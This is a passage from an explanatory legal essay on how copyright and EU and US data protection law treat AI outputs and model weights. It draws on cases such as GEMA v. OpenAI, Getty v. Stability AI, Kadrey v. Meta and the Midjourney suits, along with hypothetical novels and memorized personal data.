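But a small share can be enough if it includes the most valuable part. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine quoted about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's roughly 200,000-word memoir, or 0.15 percent. The Supreme Court rejected the magazine's fair use defense, partly because the quotations were the heart of the book. However, the memoir was still unpublished, which counted strongly against the magazine and wouldn't apply to *The Salt Ledger*.

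The result therefore depends on which phrases the model reproduced. If all ten come from the ledger entries that readers remember, the novelist has a reasonable claim. Copying ten ordinary descriptions of waves and weather would probably be trivial, even though they contain just as many words.

Even if the novelist proves substantial similarity, the defendant can still argue fair use. The court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market. This defense failed for the quiz book, even though the book had done *Seinfeld* no visible harm. The show's audience grew after the book appeared, the network that broadcast *Seinfeld* gave away copies, and the executive producer called it "a fun little book". Walker held that the owner was entitled to control the market for books based on the show, even if it chose not to publish any, and the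 court upheld an award of $403,000. A 120-word paragraph is much less likely than the quiz book to compete with anything the copyright owner might sell.

### One phrase from each of ten novels

A collage that takes 12 words from each of ten novels consists entirely of copied words, but it might not infringe any of the ten copyrights. Each novelist has a separate claim, based only on the 12 words taken from their novel. If those words are too few or too ordinary to support the claim, the copying from the other nine novels doesn't strengthen it.

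Walker discussed a similar case in a remark that wasn't necessary for the decision. If the quiz had asked a few questions about each of 84 unrelated programs, he wrote, the defendants "would have a stronger case under the de minimis doctrine". He didn't say they would win, since even a few fragments could matter to one of the owners. For example, if one of the model's ten sources were a 12-word poem instead of a novel, the collage would contain the entire poem.

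The result could also change if the ten novels belonged to one series. A court might treat the series as a single work, as Walker did with *Seinfeld*, and find that the 120 words infringe even if they would be lawful coming from ten unrelated authors. Walker cites a case in which a court added up passages from 15 separate books because they had the same copyright owner.

Proving that the model copied the phrases would also be harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a paragraph written without copying has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a 12-word phrase with a given novel. Someone who compares the paragraph with 10,000 novels should expect about ten matches by chance. Ten matches with ten different novels could therefore be coincidence, whereas ten matches with *The Salt Ledger* would be very unlikely without copying.

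A lawyer might argue instead that the collage is a derivative work of all ten novels, since the definition allows more than one source. Authors who sued OpenAI made a much broader argument, that every output of a model trained on their books is an infringing derivative work. Lemley and Cooper note that a California court dismissed that claim in 2024. The argument about the ten-novel collage could at least be based on identifiable phrases, but each author would still have to show that the collage is substantially similar to their own book.

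### The same plot in new words

Walker describes two kinds of similarity that courts distinguish. The first is quotations and close paraphrases scattered through a work. The second is copying a work's "fundamental essence or structure", which can happen even if the two works don't share a single sentence. The quiz book didn't fit either description well, but the retelling clearly copied the original's structure.

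Protection for a plot depends on how much of its detail the later work uses. Judge Learned Hand explained this in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Any play can be described in increasingly general terms, he wrote, until the description contains only ideas that nobody can own. He added that no one had ever been able to fix the boundary, and that nobody ever could. For *The Salt Ledger*, the levels might look like this:

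| What the output shares with the novel | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A clerk discovers a crime in old accounts | An idea that anyone may use |
| The clerk finds that someone is drawing a dead lighthouse keeper's wages | Probably still an idea |
| The keeper is alive, and he and the clerk's brother cause shipwrecks | Open to dispute |
| The same events in the same order, with the same turning points and closely matching characters | Probably infringes unless it is fair use |

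The retelling belongs in the last row. Changing Agnes's name and the workplace wouldn't make much difference if the rest of the story follows hers.

A ruling in October 2025 suggests that courts will take such claims against AI companies seriously. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused OpenAI's request to dismiss a claim by novelists and other authors over ChatGPT's outputs. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the decision, he examined a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He found that a reasonable jury could consider both substantially similar to Martin's work because they used its setting, plot and characters.

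Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, which asks an observer to set aside unprotected elements before comparing two works. He also discussed an older case about a book that retold eight episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in such detail that it included every plot twist in the original order. ChatGPT's summaries were less thorough, but Stein still regarded them as "most certainly attempts at abridgment or condensation" of the novels' protected elements, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

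OpenAI had compared the outputs to ChatGPT's summaries of news articles. In *The New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI, Stein had found that those summaries were not substantially similar to the originals. He distinguished the outputs from the news summaries because the news summaries mostly repeated facts and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure, while a summary of a novel repeats events that the novelist invented. Walker drew the same distinction between the Pez dispenser and the actors' biographies.

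The ruling is narrow. On a motion to dismiss, Stein only had to decide whether the claim was plausible. His two examples were also unusually detailed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes him as calling the other outputs "by and large, significantly less detailed". He expressed no view on fair use, which matters a great deal because encyclopedias, study guides and book reviews also summarize plots. If every detailed summary infringed, much of this useful writing would need a license. Fair use is the more natural way to protect it, since a court can ask whether a summary helps readers discuss a novel or replaces it.

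By the end of October 2026, Stein hadn't decided the motions for summary judgment. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that dozens of outside groups and individuals had asked to file briefs that month.

Stein's ruling would help the novelist who wrote *The Salt Ledger*, because the retelling closely follows invented events rather than real ones. But she would still have to show that the model got them from her book, perhaps through reviews or a plot summary. The name "Agnes Thole" in the output would have been good evidence, but the output used "Greta". She could instead point to a combination of unusual details. Wages paid to a drowned lighthouse keeper would be stronger evidence than a suspicious clerk, because they appear in far fewer stories.

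### Characters in new scenes

Copyright can also protect a character separately from any one plot. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, traits consistent enough to make it recognizable wherever it appears, and something especially distinctive about it. The Batmobile met these requirements, but Agnes, who appears in one novel and has no fixed image, would be less likely to.

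Sharing a few traits with a famous character isn't enough to infringe its copyright. In 1983, the owners of Superman lost a case against the makers of *The Greatest American Hero*, a television series about a clumsy schoolteacher who receives a suit with superpowers. The appeals court found the teacher too different from Superman, even though he could fly and wore a cape. A model that combines one hero's cape with another's mask and a third's backstory may similarly produce a character that infringes none of their copyrights. But a recognizable Batman can infringe even if no earlier picture shows him in that pose.

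This is why the studios' lawsuits can focus on outputs that don't match any particular film frame. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Warner Bros. later filed its own suit, and the court has combined the two. According to *Framing the Future?* (Yang, 2025), the main allegation is that Midjourney reproduces and distributes images containing the studios' characters without permission. Midjourney has denied that its system regurgitates training material.

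One practical difficulty with such claims, according to Bloomberg's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, is that the pictures vary, so a court may have to assess each one separately for both similarity and fair use. One lawyer quoted in the article adds that a user may change a picture before using it.

As of December 2026, the most recent reports show no decision on whether Midjourney's pictures infringe copyright. In July, the company asked the judge to reject the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement, arguing that an online service isn't liable merely because some people use it to infringe (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios responded that Midjourney was misreading a March Supreme Court ruling about internet providers, which they say still allows claims against companies that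 intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). If Midjourney wins on this point, the studios' claim of direct infringement will remain.

The motion was still pending in mid-October, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) described an order requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures, videos and captions used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model. The lawyers could then count the pictures of a character in the training data and check their captions. This would be strong evidence of access, though it wouldn't settle whether a given output is substantially similar.

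On May 22, 2026, a federal judge in California allowed Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to proceed with their copyright suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringe their copyrights. Like Stein's ruling, this one lets the claim continue but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law.

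### Eleven words and two seconds in EU law

EU courts first examine the part that the defendant took. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Danish company that searched newspaper articles for keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The court held that an 11-word extract can be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts did.

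The ten-novel collage may therefore be riskier in the EU than in the United States. Its phrases are one word longer than Infopaq's extracts, and a novelist wouldn't need to show that 12 words are a substantial part of the book. The words must still be original, though. A strange and memorable ledger entry might qualify. "The sea was calm that morning and the boats were going out" wouldn't, however many phrases like it were copied.

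Infopaq printed 11 words every time a keyword appeared, and it often searched for several keywords. The court also noted that, together, these extracts could reconstruct longer passages that reflect the originality of the article. Walker similarly added up the *Seinfeld* questions, and the same reasoning would help the novelist whose book supplied all ten phrases of the one-novel collage.

In *Pelham* (2019), two producers had looped about two seconds of rhythm from a recording by the German band Kraftwerk under a rap song. The Court of Justice held that record producers can object to even a very short sample, unless the new work alters it so much that listeners can't recognize it. Their right protects investment in a recording, so the sample doesn't have to be original. A novelist can't rely on that right, but the exception for unrecognizable samples could matter for music generators. Because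 the case involved a piece of an actual recording, it is less clear how it applies to a model that generates similar sounds without storing and replaying the recording.

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. A Hungarian company sued over the chatbot Gemini's use of its news articles. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

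The example in the case is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 meters long and 15 meters wide and said that critics were worried about the dolphins. None of this was in the article. Like ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the answer mixed a real subject with invented details, but here those details help the company that runs the chatbot, because they were not copied from the publisher.

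Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. The court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that anyone remains free to repeat facts in the news. But Szpunar wants the court to consider whether an answer reuses an article's form of expression so recognizably that readers no longer need the original, and whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article. Paraphrasing isn't automatically a defense, though Rijo reports that Szpunar doubts the dolphin summary meets his test.

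The test would suit outputs that closely follow an article in new words, but it offers little guidance on phrases recalled from many sources. Gemini had searched the web and retrieved the article, so the case doesn't depend on what the model had memorized. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that EU law generally permits such training under its text and data mining exception, unless publishers opt out.

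He would also hold a chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent the copying. Midjourney wants a narrower rule for US services, under which it wouldn't be responsible for what its users generate unless it actively encouraged them.

The opinion doesn't bind the court, whose judges have begun deliberating and will rule later. Thibault Schrepel criticizes the opinion's economic reasoning in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can really bargain with companies like Google. His objection concerns how publishers would get paid and doesn't affect the distinction between facts and expression.

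### Ordinary learning or large-scale taking?

AI companies argue that a model which draws on many works does what writers have always done. The US Supreme Court has accepted that human authors do this, writing in a passage Walker quotes that every book "borrows, and must necessarily borrow" from earlier ones. Midjourney and the video company Runway argue, in a proposed brief supporting OpenAI, that generative AI encourages human creativity and that training benefits the public.

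This argument is strongest for the ten-novel collage. If copying 12 words always infringed copyright, a novelist who half-remembered a phrase could owe money to a stranger, and search software would find such phrases in almost any long book. The argument is weaker for the retelling, because a human writer who followed *The Salt Ledger* scene by scene couldn't defend the result by saying that all writers learn from others.

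The opposing argument is that judging one output at a time hides how much a company takes overall. Suppose 750 users each receive a one-novel collage, and no phrase appears twice. Each collage contains only 0.13 percent of *The Salt Ledger*, but together they contain all 90,000 words. Each might be trivial on its own, but one company's model produced them all. The Google Books ruling suggests the total could matter, because Google won partly by limiting how many snippets users could see.

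But adding up fragments across outputs has problems. The 750 users don't know each other, and none of them can read the novel from their own output. A court would also have to leave out ordinary phrases that the model could have produced anyway, a problem that the coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* share. If it added up fragments across unrelated authors, it would have to decide who owns the total.

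In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory of market dilution, which does not require counting fragments, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that 13 authors had brought over the training of Meta's Llama models. He suggested that a company could harm authors by using their books to build a product that floods the market with competing books, even if none of the new books is substantially similar to theirs. A reader who buys a machine-written spy novel may not buy a human-written one. Chhabria thought famous authors might be fairly safe, but unknown writers could struggle to get noticed.

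He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered too little evidence that this was happening. His discussion of dilution therefore did not decide the case, but it is a strong hint to future plaintiffs.

The theory concerns whether training is fair use, so it doesn't make any particular output infringing. If a court accepted it, the novelist who wrote *The Salt Ledger* might be able to object to the copying of her book for training, even if the model never produced a phrase from it. She would still have no separate claim over a lawful story about the sea that the model generated.

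Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless books in very little time. The difference in scale is real, but Alsup's objection has some force, because copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. Someone who learns to write from spy novels and then publishes fifty new ones also takes sales from other spy novelists. Fair use law already disregards some harms. Walker gives the example of a devastating parody, which can destroy demand for the original, though that loss doesn't count against the parodist.

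The counterargument is that a company copies books to train its model, whereas a novelist who learns from a library book copies nothing. This leaves open whether harm from lawful outputs can count against the earlier unlicensed copying. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court in Delaware rejected fair use mainly because Ross had used the legal publisher's material to develop a substitute for the publisher's own research service. Harm from such direct competition is simpler than dilution, which would spread the harm over an entire genre and require each author to show how much of the lost income came from AI.

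In a draft report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office also accepted that dilution could count as market harm. But courts haven't settled whether it does, and Law360's *IP Notebook* still called the theory unsettled in September 2026. Stein's fair use decision in the OpenAI cases could be an important test if he addresses dilution.

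## Whether the model itself is a copy or personal data

Filtering a novel out of a chatbot's answers doesn't change the model. If the law treats the model's weights (its parameters) as a copy of the novel, the company may infringe copyright just by storing them, even if no user ever sees a sentence of the book, and anyone who downloads the model makes another copy. If the weights contain personal data, whoever holds them needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and the people concerned can ask for access, correction or deletion.

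Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to whether a model is itself a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper. Then a London court and a Munich court ruled on the question within a week of each other and came to opposite conclusions.

### A definition of memorization for lawyers

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the most developed argument that a model can be a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a specific piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Any method counts, including methods not yet invented. They compare this to the papyrus scrolls buried by the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE. The scrolls contained their text all along, even though scholars only recently found a way to read them without destroying them.

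They then argue that a model is a legal copy of whatever it has memorized. US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, either directly or with a machine. How the object stores the work doesn't matter, so a JPEG file can be a copy even though nobody can read it by eye. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls weren't copies of the music, partly because nobody could read them like sheet music, but Congress brought them under copyright law the next year.

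AI companies often argue that their models contain only statistical patterns. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern can be very specific. For example, "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of one Douglas Adams novel, and a model that learns enough patterns of this kind has learned the novel. They also consider it irrelevant that each weight may help to store many texts at once.

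The information has to come from the model, though, not from the user. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that *The New York Times* should sue toothpick makers, because someone who measured a toothpick precisely enough could decode any article from its length. But the same method could produce any other text, so the article is in the measuring instructions. A language model is different because it produces only some texts.

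Cooper and Grimmelmann think courts should use fair use to excuse a model that memorizes a work, rather than deny that the model contains a copy. They don't claim that every such model infringes the work's copyright.

### Copies pieced together from quotations

The phrase "specific piece of training data" is a problem when a model learns a work from other people's quotations. Suppose a developer removes Ilse Varga's memoir from the training data but keeps the three websites that misquote her sentence. The correct sentence is a near-exact copy of the text on each website, so the model may have memorized the websites, but it can't have memorized the memoir. Yet copying from a copy can infringe, and the legal definition requires only that people can get Varga's words out of the model. The model could therefore be a copy of part of the memoir without having memorized it.

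A novel that appears in the training data only through reviews is harder to classify. Suppose fifty reviews each quote a different single page, and a model has memorized all fifty. Cooper and Grimmelmann allow a piece of training data to span several training examples, but they have in mind a news article that software has split up, not fifty texts by different people. Their account of the legal definition is more helpful. They say a disc that alternates enough scenes from *Barbie* with enough from *Oppenheimer* is a copy of both films, so a work doesn't have to be in one continuous block.

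It still matters who puts the pages in order. The model supplies the order if a user can get the next page by asking for it, but if the user needs the novel to sort the outputs, some of the information comes from the user, as it does with the toothpick.

The fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues don't fit the technical definition. About half of the tokens in each training version were wrong, so the completed article wasn't a near-exact copy of any training text. A court that asked only whether people could get the article out of the model might still call the model a copy.

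Cooper and Grimmelmann also discuss pictures that DALL·E 3 made of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No training image shows that scene, so they classify the pictures as generalization, but they note that the likeness may still matter for copyright. They leave open whether a model that can draw a protected character in any pose is a copy of the character. The legal definition of a copy, read literally, might cover such a model, since anyone can use it to see the character.

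### Is the work straightforward to extract?

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a narrower view and find a copy only if getting the work out of the model is straightforward. Lemley has represented defendants, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper also co-wrote the broader definition.

Lemley and Cooper don't think the wording of the Copyright Act settles whether a model is a copy, because the Act's definitions contradict each other. Under a literal reading, only something made with the author's permission can be a copy, so no copy could infringe. Courts ignore this problem, and Lemley and Cooper instead compare models with older technologies.

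Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first *Harry Potter* book every time with the right settings. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of the book in the model, or instructions so complete that the difference wouldn't matter. A word processor, by contrast, can produce any novel, but only if the user types it in. The video game *No Man's Sky* uses an algorithm to generate planets as players reach them, and a court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited isn't yet stored in the game.

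It is harder to say whether a model contains a text that it produces only once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a tree of possible continuations. If the branch that matches a novel is already stored in the model, then so are the 999 others, and the model would have to contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that such a model holds only ingredients, and that the copy is made when someone generates it.

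They also give a good reason to doubt this. Because of its training, the model would reproduce the novel's passage about once in every 1,000 attempts, while each of the 999 other outputs might have a probability of one in 100 million and never appear again.

The number of attempts needed to extract a passage also depends on the method. A passage with a probability of 0.1 percent may still be by far the most likely continuation, in which case beam search can find it every time. The same weights would then look like a copy under beam search but only like the ingredients for one under random sampling. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer can change as extraction methods improve, so a developer releasing a model can't be sure whether it is distributing copies.

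Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying for other reasons too. A company that keeps its model private makes relatively few copies of the weights, but every download of an open model would be another infringing copy, even though open models aren't more harmful to authors. Courts could also order a model destroyed, because nobody knows how to remove a single work from it cleanly. They would prefer a rule based only on outputs. Under current law, a court might come close to this by treating a copy that users can't reach as trivial or as fair use.

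Their test works fairly well for text learned from altered copies, because it doesn't depend on where the model learned the text. If the opening words of Varga's sentence reliably produce the rest, the model contains that sentence, whichever websites it came from. A novel that emerges only as thousands of short matches from many outputs looks more like ingredients. The study of 81 books that pooled such matches is also limited as evidence because the researchers had fine-tuned the models, so the weights they tested were, as Lemley and Cooper point out, no longer the ones companies offer to the public.

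### Carlini's warning about privacy research

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from privacy research. Carlini, who led many of those studies, urges caution about using it to settle copyright cases. Privacy researchers need undeniable examples of a leak rather than a fair estimate of how much a model has copied. When Carlini's team extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion, they counted only those almost identical, pixel by pixel, to a training picture. In a passage that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, he explains that he cared more about a lower bound nobody could dispute than about the best estimate.

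That count is probably lower than the number of pictures a judge would consider copied, since a picture can infringe without being nearly identical to the original. Counts of memorized text can be too high, because they include license notices and other boilerplate that may have little or no copyright protection.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German songs. It argued that simple questions were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On November 11, 2025, the Munich court largely agreed. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

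The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. It didn't matter that the model stored the lyrics as numbers spread across its weights, because people could still make them visible with technical help. The court also rejected OpenAI's defense under the text and data mining exception. That exception allows copying works to analyze them, but in the court's view it doesn't allow a model to keep them afterward.

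ChatGPT had changed or invented some of the words, but the copyright claim against OpenAI still succeeded because the original parts of the lyrics remained recognizable. GEMA also argued that attributing the altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and private life under German law. The court dismissed that claim. According to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm's summary, the court didn't consider the changes a serious enough intrusion into the songwriters' professional lives.

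This reasoning would help an author whose words a model reproduces with a few mistakes. It is less clear how the court would rule if the training data had contained only misquotations, since it relied on a comparison with lyrics that were in the data.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the model and its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to IRIS Merlin (2026), a European database of media law. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the copying and pay damages. The company appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

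The Munich judges didn't refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. IRIS Merlin reports that they expected that court to clarify the law in *Like Company v. Google*. Clarification now looks less likely, because Advocate General Szpunar has advised the court not to answer that case's questions about training.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion. It dropped that claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that importing the finished model was illegal. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

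Judge Joanna Smith ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI on November 4, 2025. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that she accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model on a server could count as one. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy or contain one. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her as saying that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

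Getty mainly argued that Stability had copied its photographs to make the model. Smith replied that this wasn't enough, even if the copying happened while Stability was making the model, according to the extract in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had outputs that matched nine songs, whereas Getty's case over the model didn't depend on showing that the model had memorized particular photographs. Lemley and Cooper also note that the courts considered different evidence about different kinds of models. The London ruling therefore only weakly supports the general claim that image models never contain copies, and Carlini's team had already extracted a recognizable training photograph of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

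Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 but refused Stability permission to appeal her separate trademark findings, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty maintains that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy. The Court of Appeal hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, memorization may not matter in some British cases, because importing a model made abroad from unlicensed pictures could be illegal even if nobody could extract a picture from it.

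### American cases without infringing outputs

US courts haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, which Judge Chhabria called "nonsensical" in an early ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The US Copyright Office has said that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no cases for this.

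In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors claimed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge Alsup assumed this was true and still held that the training was fair use. He relied heavily on the fact that the authors hadn't alleged that any infringing output reached users, since Anthropic filtered its models' answers. He wrote that the authors would have had "a different case" if users had seen infringing text.

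His reasoning suggests that a company may lawfully keep a model that has memorized books if the books stay inside it. But he only assumed that the models contained copies, so the ruling isn't a precedent on whether they do. He also held that fair use didn't cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

The lack of copied output also mattered in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta's expert couldn't get its Llama models to produce more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that Llama harmed the authors by letting people read their books.

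Later research makes this conclusion about Llama less certain. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorized some books, including *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. But the model may produce much of the memorized text too rarely for an ordinary user to extract it, so the finding doesn't prove that Chhabria was wrong.

The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling against Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* bears only indirectly on these cases. Ross had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to build a legal search tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon. Ross's tool gave users the court decisions themselves, not the summaries, but the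 lower court had still rejected its fair use defense. A lack of copied output therefore helps an AI company but doesn't guarantee a win.

### When is a model anonymous?

Data protection law raises a similar question, but its test is whether information relates to an identifiable person, regardless of wording. The GDPR excludes anonymous information, so a model's weights fall outside it only if they are anonymous.

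The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant.
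- The likelihood of obtaining such data through prompts, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the available technology and other information that could help. They also consider who can use the model, so a developer who publishes the weights will usually need better evidence than one who gives access only to employees. The board expects developers to document their tests, including those for membership inference and attacks that reconstruct training data.

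This is a stricter test than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright cases. A phone number that takes 1,000 attempts to extract could easily make a model personal data, even though a passage that takes as many attempts may not make it a copy. The test also has to hold for every person in the training data, not just most of them.

### Hamburg's argument

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued the opposite in a discussion paper. It said that large language models don't store personal data, so the GDPR doesn't regulate simply storing a model. The GDPR would still apply to training, prompts and outputs. Under this view, Varga could ask a company to correct what its chatbot told people about her, but not to delete her from the model.

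The authority pointed out that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships. A fragment of a name doesn't identify anyone by itself, and it isn't an identifier like an IP address, which EU judges have treated as personal data in some circumstances. A correct statement about someone could also be a coincidence, and attacks that extract training data may take disproportionate effort.

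The argument about fragments is unconvincing, because a digital medical record also consists of pieces that mean nothing on their own. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point about image files. The argument about coincidence is a good reason to run a matched comparison, but coincidence is very unlikely to explain why GPT-2 reproduced a person's name, address and phone number together.

The amount of effort is a more serious consideration, but it varies from model to model and from person to person, so it can't support a rule that no language model contains personal data. Regulators who measure it are close to applying the board's test.

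Hamburg's approach gives businesses more certainty than the board's opinion. A small company that uses someone else's model can't inspect the training data, and under Hamburg's approach it wouldn't break the law merely because the developer had trained the model unlawfully. The board's opinion may require the company to check how the developer obtained the data.

### Later guidance and legislation

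In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance that follows the board in requiring developers to test whether people can extract personal data from a model. The CNIL also accepts that a chatbot built on a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside the GDPR if strong filters make it unlikely enough that users could obtain the data. The company that holds the unfiltered model would still have to comply.

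In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v. SRB* that pseudonymized data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. Whether it is can depend on whether the recipient has a realistic way to identify the person. The same reasoning could apply to a model that links information about people only to their usernames, though the case wasn't about AI.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would require developers to remove any sensitive information, such as health data, that they found in a model. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the information out of the model's outputs. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position because it assumes that a model can contain personal data.

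Since January 2025, California's privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

### Assembling Ilse Varga's diagnosis from two answers

Suppose a model has memorized both the newsletter that reveals Varga's pseudonym, greyheron52, and the forum post about dialysis. It never connects them, but a user can ask who greyheron52 is and, in a separate conversation, what illness greyheron52 has. If each correct answer appears once in ten attempts, someone who asks both questions 29 times has about a 91 percent chance of seeing both. The approaches lead to different results:

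| Approach | Does the law cover the model's weights? |
|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | Yes, because anyone can get the information with a few dozen cheap questions |
| Hamburg | No, but it covers the prompts and answers |
| CNIL | Yes, though a chatbot with strong enough filters might fall outside the GDPR |
| California | Probably, if the law covers the company and the information, because the model can output it |

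Under the board's test, the first answer alone is enough to bring the model under the GDPR, because the link between Varga's name and her pseudonym is already personal data. Combining the two answers makes the leak much more harmful but doesn't change whether the law applies.

Filters would work less well here than against a direct question about Varga's health. A filter that blocks medical claims about named people would let both answers through, because one contains no medical claim and the other contains no real name. So a company relying on the CNIL's approach would need to test series of questions as well as single answers.

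The result is less certain if the model has memorized only the forum post. If the newsletter is online, almost anyone can find it and work out who greyheron52 is, so the post is probably still personal data under the board's test. If the birdwatching club sent the newsletter only to its members, they could identify Varga but the developer probably couldn't. Under *EDPS v. SRB*, the same weights might contain her personal data when a club member downloads them but not while they are on the developer's server.

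The model has probably retained too little about most people mentioned once on an obscure forum for anyone to extract their data. But a developer would have to show this for everyone in the training data before calling the model anonymous.

If a model only guessed Varga's illness from her Thursday visits to the clinic, the answer would still be personal data, like ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But the answer wouldn't show that the weights contained anything about Varga, and deleting information about her from the model wouldn't prevent the same guess.
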